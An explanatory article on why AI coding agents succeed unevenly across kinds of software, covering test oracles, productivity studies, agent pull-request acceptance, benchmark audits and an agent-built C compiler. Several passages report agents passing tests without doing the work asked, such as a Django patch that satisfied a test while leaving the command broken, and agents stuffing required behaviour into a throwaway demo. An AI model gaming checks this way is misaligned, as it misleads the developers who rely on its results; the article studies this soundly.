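# Do AI coding assistants work equally well for all kinds of software? Why some software is harder to verify

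## Coding agents, tests and specifications

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands and tests, repeating these steps until it judges a programming task done. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes a request in ordinary English and returns a finished change. Agents had become very capable by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

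Whether agents do equally well on every kind of software is a harder question. A *kind of software* here means a class of programs with a common purpose and setting, such as web applications or flight control. Agents always work within a *workflow*, which consists of the instructions, tests, tools, review and release steps that turn their output into running software. A workflow that works well for one kind of software may fail on another, often because neither people nor tools can tell when the code is wrong. In those cases, the failure has little to do with how well the agent writes code.

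Two small programs illustrate the difference. One sorts a list, and the other forecasts tomorrow's rainfall from today's air pressure, humidity and wind.

### One task, from request to submission

Suppose a programmer at a shop asks an agent for a function that sorts customers by surname. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the request and searches the project for the relevant files, such as the one that defines a customer record.
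2. It writes the function.
3. It runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one.
4. A test fails. The error output shows that the function crashed on a customer with no surname.
5. The agent changes the function so that such customers go last, and runs the tests again.
6. Everything passes. The agent reports that it has added the function, and stops.

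Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the loop runs as long as the model keeps requesting tool calls, and ends when the model writes a message to the user instead. The basic loop does not require anything outside the model to confirm that the work is right.

A person writes the initial request, but whether anyone reviews the agent's later actions depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before each file edit and shell command, so the user can object to what an edit does. In automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. This protects against an agent deleting the customer database, but not against errors such as putting Young before Adams in an alphabetical list.

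How a task ends varies just as much, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes several arrangements. In the simplest, the agent returns its work and the user checks it manually before writing the next request. In another, the user sets a condition in advance, such as a number of passing tests, and a second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or the attempts run out. In the most automated, a schedule or an event starts the work, and no human takes part in real time. For example, an agent might look for new bug reports every hour, fix what it finds, and have other agents judge the fixes.

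*Review* means a person reading a code change before it is accepted. Software is *trusted without review* when its owners accept changes on automatic checks alone. An AI agent reading another agent's code counts as an automatic check.

### What it means for a program to be right

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, whether it is written down or just understood. For sorting, a decent specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items that went in. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

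*Verification* is checking that a program meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the specification is what users need. For example, a Dutch directory lists Jan de Vries under V, while a Belgian one lists him under D. If the specification for a Utrecht shop's customer list puts him under D, a function that does so passes verification but fails validation. Further testing against the same specification will not reveal the problem.

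Verification requires an *oracle*, the software engineering term for a way to decide whether an output is right. An oracle can be an expected value, another program, a rule or a person. Sorting has a good one, because a few lines of code can compare each item with its neighbour and check that nothing is missing. This works on any list, even one that nobody has sorted before.

The rainfall function is harder to check. Suppose it predicts 4 millimetres for tomorrow, and a day later the rain gauge shows 7. This proves very little, since faultless forecasting programs miss by that much too. If the agent mixed up two units, so that the function slightly overstates humidity, the output would still be a plausible amount of rain. Several partial oracles are available. A rule can reject negative rainfall. An older forecasting program can provide a forecast for comparison, though it may share the fault,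 or may disagree because the new program is better. Scoring the function against years of past weather would expose a gross error, but a small one could be indistinguishable from the ordinary inaccuracy of forecasts. Scientific programmers have faced this problem for decades, as the section on scientific software describes.

How hard an error is to detect is separate from how much harm it can do. Software is *safety-critical* when its failure can injure or kill people. The humidity mistake is a nuisance if the forecast only helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but the same code is safety-critical if it controls the gates of a dam.

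### Why passing tests is weaker than being correct

Tests check only a sample of a program's possible inputs. A list of ten 32-bit whole numbers can take about 2 × 10^96 different forms, so even an enormous set of tests covers almost none of them. Testing still works most of the time because a program usually treats most inputs the same way. Faults tend to occur in exceptions, such as an empty list, a list with duplicates or a customer with no surname. If a fault appears on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. A *formal proof* is a machine-checked argument that a program has a stated property for every input covered by its assumptions, but someone still has to state the right property.

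Tests also check only for what their author thought of, and adding more tests of the same sort does not help. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a real case in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Programs often hold output and release it in batches, and a "flush" command releases whatever is waiting. On one of Django's output objects, that command did not reach the underlying output. The project's official test for the repair writes some text, flushes, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush reached the underlying output at any point. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command itself broken. The test passed because the writes had triggered the flush it checked for. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called the command by itself,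 no flush reached the underlying output. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no flush, which Django had previously handled. A different model repaired the command correctly and got the same result on the official test.

The test's author presumably didn't anticipate a repair that flushed in the wrong place, so the agent need not have been cheating.

Researchers who measure agents therefore distinguish *visible tests*, which the agent can run while it works, from *hidden tests*, which are run only after it finishes. The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, and hidden tests normally decide what counts as solved. A patch can pass the visible tests and still fail the hidden ones. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of one mid-sized model at the moment when a test the agent had chosen to run passed for the first time.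 In about half of the runs, the agent had chosen the same file or module that the hidden tests belonged to. Even in those runs, 28% of the patches failed the hidden tests.

Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the agent may then aim to pass the tests rather than build what was asked for. In the experiments in *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Agents without access to the tests used to judge their work built too little of the library. Those with access passed the tests by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library itself unused or missing.

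Hidden tests are also written by people, who can miss requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took 644 patches from four models that had passed the functional tests for an issue, and ran a second set of tests for the kind of constraints that come up in code review. About a third of the patches (221) failed the second set, even though the agents had received these constraints along with the task.

Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, so the quality of those tests matters. One way to measure it is to plant small faults in a working program and see whether any test fails. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), the configuration with the most passing tests produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, but caught all the planted faults for only 33.8%. Most of the inadequate tests ran the faulty code and still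 passed. A comparable test for the shop would call the sorting function and check only that the result has the right length, which would give good coverage without an adequate oracle.

### Making mistakes and noticing them

People who ask whether agents are "good at" some kind of software are usually asking both whether agents make more mistakes there and whether those mistakes are harder to notice.

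A hypothetical example shows why it helps to separate how often an agent makes mistakes from how often checks catch them. Suppose an agent gets 20 out of 100 sorting tasks wrong and the tests catch 19 of those mistakes, so one bad change gets through. If the same agent gets only 5 out of 100 forecasting tasks wrong, but the available checks catch just one of those mistakes, four bad changes get through.

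There is good evidence that coding agents succeed more often at some kinds of work than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that its agents finish research work without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. An older explanation for such differences concerns training data. Brodsky's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* (2025) describes an MIT-led study which found that language models struggled more with rare programming languages and specialised libraries, and that agents tended to be less effective in scientific computing and on poorly documented internal tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gaps may have changed in size, and the ranking may have changed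 too.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of twenty requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request built on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, and the agents never saw the results. The agents succeeded on an average of 95% of the requests taken one at a time, but completed only 51% of the chains.

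That drop is less serious than it looks, because small failure rates compound. Multiplying a 95% success rate over twenty steps gives a 36% chance that every step succeeds, and 39% of the chains in fact had no misses or breakages. It is more informative to compare how agents handle the same request on different starting code. When an agent's earlier code had passed its hidden tests, agents building on it did only one percentage point worse on average than agents building on human code. When the earlier code contained a mistake that nobody had flagged, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than it did on the developers' own code.

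The agents repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request when they were not told of a failure, and between 28% and 60% when they were told only that verification had failed. So in many cases the agent could have fixed the mistake but didn't know there was one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found a similar problem across Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

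Anthropic recommends using a second agent with fresh context as a reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, declaring in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection. But when Cuadron and Gupta's ten models judged finished implementations, their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. Reviewers with better information might do better, but verdicts this unreliable are a weak basis for skipping human review.

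How well agents write a program and how easily people can verify it are separate questions, but in practice they are related. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a score reinforces the attempts that succeed. That score is easier to produce when the result can be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, makes this point about new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If that pattern also holds within software, agents may make the most mistakes on the programs whose faults are hardest to notice.

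Benchmarks can't easily confirm this, because they include only tasks that come with tests separating right answers from wrong ones. That requirement admits sorting functions easily but excludes most rainfall forecasts. This is a problem of *external validity*, which is whether an effect measured in one setting holds in another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a sense of how large the discrepancy could be. It compares the length of task, in human working hours, that agents complete 80% of the time as implied by benchmarks and as observed inside companies. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figure from a general capability score, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Even a gap a tenth that size would be reason to ask what software people were working on in any study that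 measures the effect of coding agents.

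## What productivity studies measured, and on which software

One of the best-known estimates of how much AI speeds up programming comes from a single small program. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggested code as they typed, were 55.8% more productive, according to the literature review in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Later experiments with 4,867 developers inside companies found a smaller gain, with 26% more tasks completed. Like a sorting function, a basic server has many existing examples, and a short script can test it by sending requests and checking the replies.

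### METR's trials with working developers

METR tested something closer to ordinary work. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They worked through 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

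Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the result an unreliable signal of what AI was doing for productivity. The raw estimates that METR (2026) published are these:

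| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that the experiment lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and some refused to take part. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

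It is unclear which way other problems biased the results. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than under the other, so part of a difference in time could reflect a difference in quality. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

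One remedy METR considered was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published at the end of November 2026, describes a pilot of that design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

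A fixed task stops developers from withholding the work that suits AI best. But everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8 is a comparison between two models and can't replace the 19%. Most of that task can also be scored with a clock, which makes it one of the easier kinds of programming to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much wider in scope, but it covers AI research rather than different kinds of software. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

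### Project age, difficulty and language

METR's estimates pool all their repositories. The best-known attempt to break the effect down comes from Stanford University, where researchers collected the code histories of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, by Denisov-Blanch, presents the gains by task difficulty, project age and programming language popularity. The data run to the first quarter of 2025, before Claude Code was generally available.

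| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Established projects | 15–20% | 0–10% |
| Popular languages (Python, Java) | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Rare languages (COBOL, Haskell, Elixir) | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

The slides label these figures "orientative guidelines" and give slightly different ranges for new and established projects in different places, so the figures are better for ranking types of project than for forecasting gains. METR's second trial doesn't obviously fit the ranking. Its new recruits brought smaller and less mature projects, where I would expect larger gains based on the Stanford figures, yet they showed the smaller speed-up. I would not call this a contradiction, given METR's selection problems.

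The size of a productivity gain depends heavily on how it is measured. The Stanford group trained a model to imitate panels of 10 to 15 experts, who judged each code change on quality, complexity and the time it would take to write. At one company, the number of proposed changes rose by 14% after it adopted AI. By the group's measure, however, useful output rose by only 1%, code quality fell by 9% and rework went up 2.6 times. Even this better measure depends on how the code looks to an expert, and code that reports humidity in the wrong units can still look well written.

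The figures for rare languages fit the explanation Brodsky reported, that models do worse where they have seen fewer training examples. But the same language can be used for different kinds of software. Python can run a shop's website or a rainfall forecast, and the forecast's results are harder to check for correctness.

The language gap may also have narrowed. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month when a developer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of that rise remained when Quispe and Xu excluded changes Claude had co-written. They don't treat it as settled that Claude Code caused the rise, since someone may install it because they have just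 decided to write a program in Rust.

Their study measures which languages people publish code in, not whether the code is correct. There is some reason to worry about correctness, because a Python programmer who publishes Rust through an agent is less able to read the result. Agents could therefore make rare languages easier to write in while weakening code review in those languages.

### From writing code to releasing it

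Developers save work to a project in units called *commits*, and a *release* is a finished version that users can install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared commits and releases using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their use of AI tools. It matched developers who had adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not, and followed both groups over time.

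Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, so developers were making roughly twice as many commits per release as before. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers made no release estimate for autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly. The 30% presumably reflects the other two kinds of tool.

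Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the changes, merge them and decide that the product is ready, and AI did little to speed up those stages. The researchers put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, while a high one would mean that either can readily replace the other. At 0.25, a large increase in AI-generated code helps only a little unless human effort grows too.

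Checking is one of those human stages, so releases might lag furthest behind commits where software is hardest to verify. The study doesn't test this, and bottlenecks may not be the only cause of the lag. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not, which could mean that nobody needed many of the extra apps.

### Which software the studies covered

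*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. Its measure was Hedges' g, the difference between the average results with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The pooled estimate favoured AI by 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

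The setting mattered a great deal:

| Setting | Studies | Pooled effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 |
| Open source | 4 | 0.01 |

Only the effect measured in laboratory studies differed reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and well defined, and participants don't need to learn an existing codebase first. Half the studies therefore used the kind of task for which code is easiest to write and check.

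Six of the 14 studies used Python, two used JavaScript, one used C++ and five mixed several languages. Language made no detectable difference to the effect, which seems to conflict with the Stanford figures. But the comparison could hardly have detected a difference with so few studies, none of them devoted to a language like COBOL.

Maier and colleagues examined six possible reasons for the differences between studies, including setting, language and the participants' experience, but not the purpose of the software. If the mixed samples included flight software, databases or financial contracts, their results were averaged with the others. The outcomes were also narrow, with nine studies measuring time, four counting commits and one counting lines of code. In any of these studies, a wrong program finished quickly could count as a gain unless the experimenters had their own way of rejecting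 it.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, judged it not yet feasible to pool such studies in a statistical meta-analysis. They found 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used about five. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested findings included many more neutral and negative results. This pattern is consistent with the mistaken impressions in METR's first trial.

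Both positions seem reasonable. The pooled 0.33 is hard to interpret as a quantity, but the difference between laboratory and real-project results is large and agrees with what METR and the Stanford group found.

### Why an accepted change may still be wrong

Open-source projects offer much more data on agents. An agent, or the person running it, submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. Most of the research uses a dataset called AIDev. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes the dataset's selection from popular projects, which holds 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents behind them are now old.

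How often maintainers accept AI agents' changes varies with the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged 84% of routine chores, 82% of documentation changes, 66% of new features, 66% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

Breakdowns by kind of software are rarer. In *A Domain-Level Empirical Characterization of AI-Authored Pull Requests*, Jie, Ke and Lyu used GPT-5 to sort 2,000 pull requests into 15 subject areas. Acceptance rates were around 70–80% for user interfaces and documentation, and often below 40% for machine learning, systems code and data processing. Reviews also took longer in the harder areas, averaging about 70 to 100 hours, compared with 20 to 40 in the easier ones.

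This is the most direct evidence so far that agents' success depends on the kind of software, but it is weak. GPT-5's labels exactly matched the human labels in only 40% of the cases used to check them. The sample had equal numbers of open and closed pull requests, although more than 92% of pull requests in the dataset were closed. GPU code, which runs on graphics processors, had too few cases to report. The labels also describe the change rather than the project, so a correction to a medical device's manual would count as documentation.

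Direct comparisons between projects give less consistent results. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that acceptance rates for Android apps were 100% for translation work, 88% for user interfaces, and much lower for new features and restructuring. For iPhone apps, acceptance rates didn't vary significantly with the type of task.

The percentages also depend on what researchers count. Pinna and colleagues found a 68% acceptance rate for Copilot, but they included only closed pull requests that had drawn a review or comment from someone else. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports an average of 45% for Copilot across task types, counting merged pull requests as a share of all those submitted. The percentages also depend on which agents a study includes. *Understanding the Rejection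 of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 46% of bug fixes from four agents, but it leaves out Codex. In Rahman and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 82% of Codex's fixes.

Even a perfectly measured acceptance rate would not show how often code is correct, because maintainers often reject changes for reasons unrelated to faults. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were duplicates, had gone stale or had hit some other obstacle in the project's workflow, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. Maintainers reject some of people's own pull requests too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) gives acceptance rates of 91.0% for people's pull requests and 83.8% for Claude Code's. Acceptance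 also varies with how often a project has merged agents' work before. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers accepted 33% of agents' performance fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in repositories that had merged over 90%.

Merging a pull request doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it closely. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. A reviewer can read a change carefully without leaving a comment. But Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, so the person who merged a change may sometimes be the one who asked for it.

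The most serious problem with acceptance rate is that it can rise when checking gets worse. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them wrong, and the maintainers merge every change they see no fault in. If they catch 18 of the mistakes, they merge 82 changes, two of them bad. If the software is harder to judge and they catch only two, they merge 98 changes, 18 of them bad. The agent has a higher acceptance rate on the software that is harder to judge, even though it made the same number of mistakes. A low acceptance rate for systems code could therefore mean either that agents write it badly or that its maintainers are unusually careful.

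### Tests as judges

Benchmarks use tests instead of maintainers' judgment to evaluate code changes. For much of 2024 and 2025, the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a real bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time. Hidden tests then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken.

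OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%, about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so any solution that called its function something else failed.

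The audit also found that all the leading models OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one project's original fix exactly. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorized solutions, which wouldn't help an agent with a company's private code.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the faults had the opposite effect from those in the earlier benchmark, because they could let an incomplete solution pass. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too limited to check the requested feature.

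METR (2026) estimated that maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR's estimate adjusts for this strictness.

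Some of those rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions. In others, the change broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. METR doesn't read the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share is probably different now.

METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often tests reject good work seem to conflict, but they can both be true if many tests could reject a correct answer and most failed changes are wrong anyway. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests *could* reject a correct answer, on problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them.

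These findings all come from Python projects that mostly serve other programmers and have public code, years of accumulated tests and maintainers who know them well. Benchmarks for other fields have begun to appear, such as SWE-bench Science for scientific code. But if tests misclassify this many changes in such favourable conditions, pass rates deserve more suspicion in fields with less reliable ways to check whether output is correct.

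### Applying the averages to something new

The pooled effect of 0.33 has an interval of 0.09 to 0.58, which describes the average across many settings. The range for one new setting, such as the use of agents at a company that writes railway signalling software, must also account for how much settings differ from each other. With Maier and colleagues' figures, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.7 to 1.4, from a marked slowdown to an enormous gain. This range also assumes that railway signalling resembles the settings already studied, which is doubtful.

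The company can still use these studies to set some expectations. Its engineers will be poor judges of their own speed, so it should time the work. The tool will probably look better in a quick demonstration on a new project than it does on the company's old, complicated code. Agents may also produce far more code than the company's reviewers and testers can check, in which case hiring more reviewers and testers could help more than buying a better agent.

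The productivity studies did not measure the rate of undetected faults, so the company cannot get that rate from their averages. It could get a rough estimate by planting faults in a copy of its own code, but only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

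## A C compiler built by agents against an existing compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Compilers are intricate, but they are about as easy to check as large programs get, so building one shows what agents can do when the oracles are good.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the language most operating systems are written in. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000.

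The compiler could build a bootable version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried, including the "torture" suite of GCC, a widely used free C compiler that dates from 1987.

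### Where the human effort went

Each agent had its own isolated copy of the code, and a loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name into a shared folder, and any other agent that wanted the same task had to pick another. No agent coordinated the others, and most took the next obvious problem.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini wanted a nearly perfect check, because without one "Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini collected good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests on every change.

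Carlini also had to adapt the tests to language models. A test run printed only a few lines, because long output would crowd out more useful information in the agent's context. The details went into a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for it. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken anything. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the files.

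Nobody supervised the agents' individual changes, but they did have human help. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and had to find a solution when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug.

### Finding the faulty files with GCC

The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or open-source program. The kernel is a single program made from thousands of files, and a failed boot gives little indication of which file the compiler got wrong. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

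Carlini got around this with *differential testing*, which means giving two programs the same input and investigating any difference in the results. The second program, in this case GCC, serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance.

Two correct compilers usually translate the same source code into different instructions, so comparing those instructions directly would not have helped. The compiled programs do have to behave the same way, and one program can combine files from different compilers. Carlini's test harness therefore compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

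Suppose the kernel has only eight files, and the new compiler translates file 6 wrongly. For simplicity, this search splits the files in half instead of at random:

| Files for the new compiler (GCC compiles the rest) | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Boots | The fault is in 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| 5, 6 | Fails | The fault is in 5 or 6 |
| 5 | Boots | The fault is in 6 |

This takes three attempts, and a thousand files would take only about ten. Agents that start from different random selections also tend to run into different faults, so all 16 could again work at the same time.

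The search assumes that a single file can cause the failure by itself. Carlini also had to deal with pairs of files that worked when the new compiler compiled either one but failed when it compiled both. For example, suppose code in file 3 passes a 32-bit number to code in file 6, using a 64-bit storage slot in the processor. The new compiler's code for file 3 leaves junk in the unused half of the slot, and its code for file 6 reads the whole slot. GCC's code for file 3 would put zeros in the unused half, and GCC's code for file 6 would ignore that half, so using GCC for either file prevents the failure.

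*Delta debugging*, an automatic method for shrinking a failing case to a smaller one that still fails, can find such pairs. It keeps one group of files fixed while it searches the other. Suppose the kernel fails when the new compiler handles all eight files:

| Files for the new compiler | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Boots | These files don't fail by themselves |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | Boots | The failure needs files from both halves |
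| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | Fails | One of the pair is 5 or 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Boots | It is 6 |
| 6 and 1, 2 | Boots | The other is 3 or 4 |
| 6 and 3 | Fails | The pair is 3 and 6 |

A kernel that boots is good but not conclusive evidence that the compiler works, because booting runs only some of the kernel's code. If the compiler mistranslated the driver for a printer that the test machine doesn't have, the kernel would still boot.

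GCC isn't a perfect reference either. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 new bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. If a new compiler disagrees with GCC, the error may therefore be in GCC, and comparing the two won't reveal an error they share.

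### Why compilers are unusually easy to check

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a written standard for C, so nobody has to ask users what a C program should do. Most of the validation happened decades ago. Carlini could therefore make a short request for an optimizing compiler, written from scratch and compatible with GCC, that could compile Linux and target several kinds of processor.

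A standard also makes it possible to write a *conformance suite*, a collection of tests that any implementation of the standard should pass. Compiler developers have been building test suites for decades, and the agents could use these from the first day.

Existing programs provide another check. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering, describes the huge stock of open-source code as a new kind of language specification, since compiling much of it into working programs is an effective measure of a compiler's correctness. For example, a compiler that breaks SQLite probably has a bug, even though SQLite wasn't written to test compilers.

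The feedback is also clear, because a compiled program normally either works or doesn't. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Clang compiler, lists this among the reasons compilers suit AI systems, along with their layered structure and consistent naming.

*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) distinguishes compiler crashes, which people notice immediately, from *miscompilations*, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code. A miscompilation can go unnoticed until the compiled program fails in use. A miscompiled rainfall forecasting program, for example, might give figures that are only a few millimetres out. Unlike other software, a compiler can be checked for such errors in a practical way, by compiling the same program with GCC and comparing the outputs of the two compiled versions.

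### What the tests did not secure

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 got much further, but its compiler still had serious limitations:

- Even with every optimization switched on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization switched off.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were unfinished and somewhat buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
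- It failed on some projects, so it couldn't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
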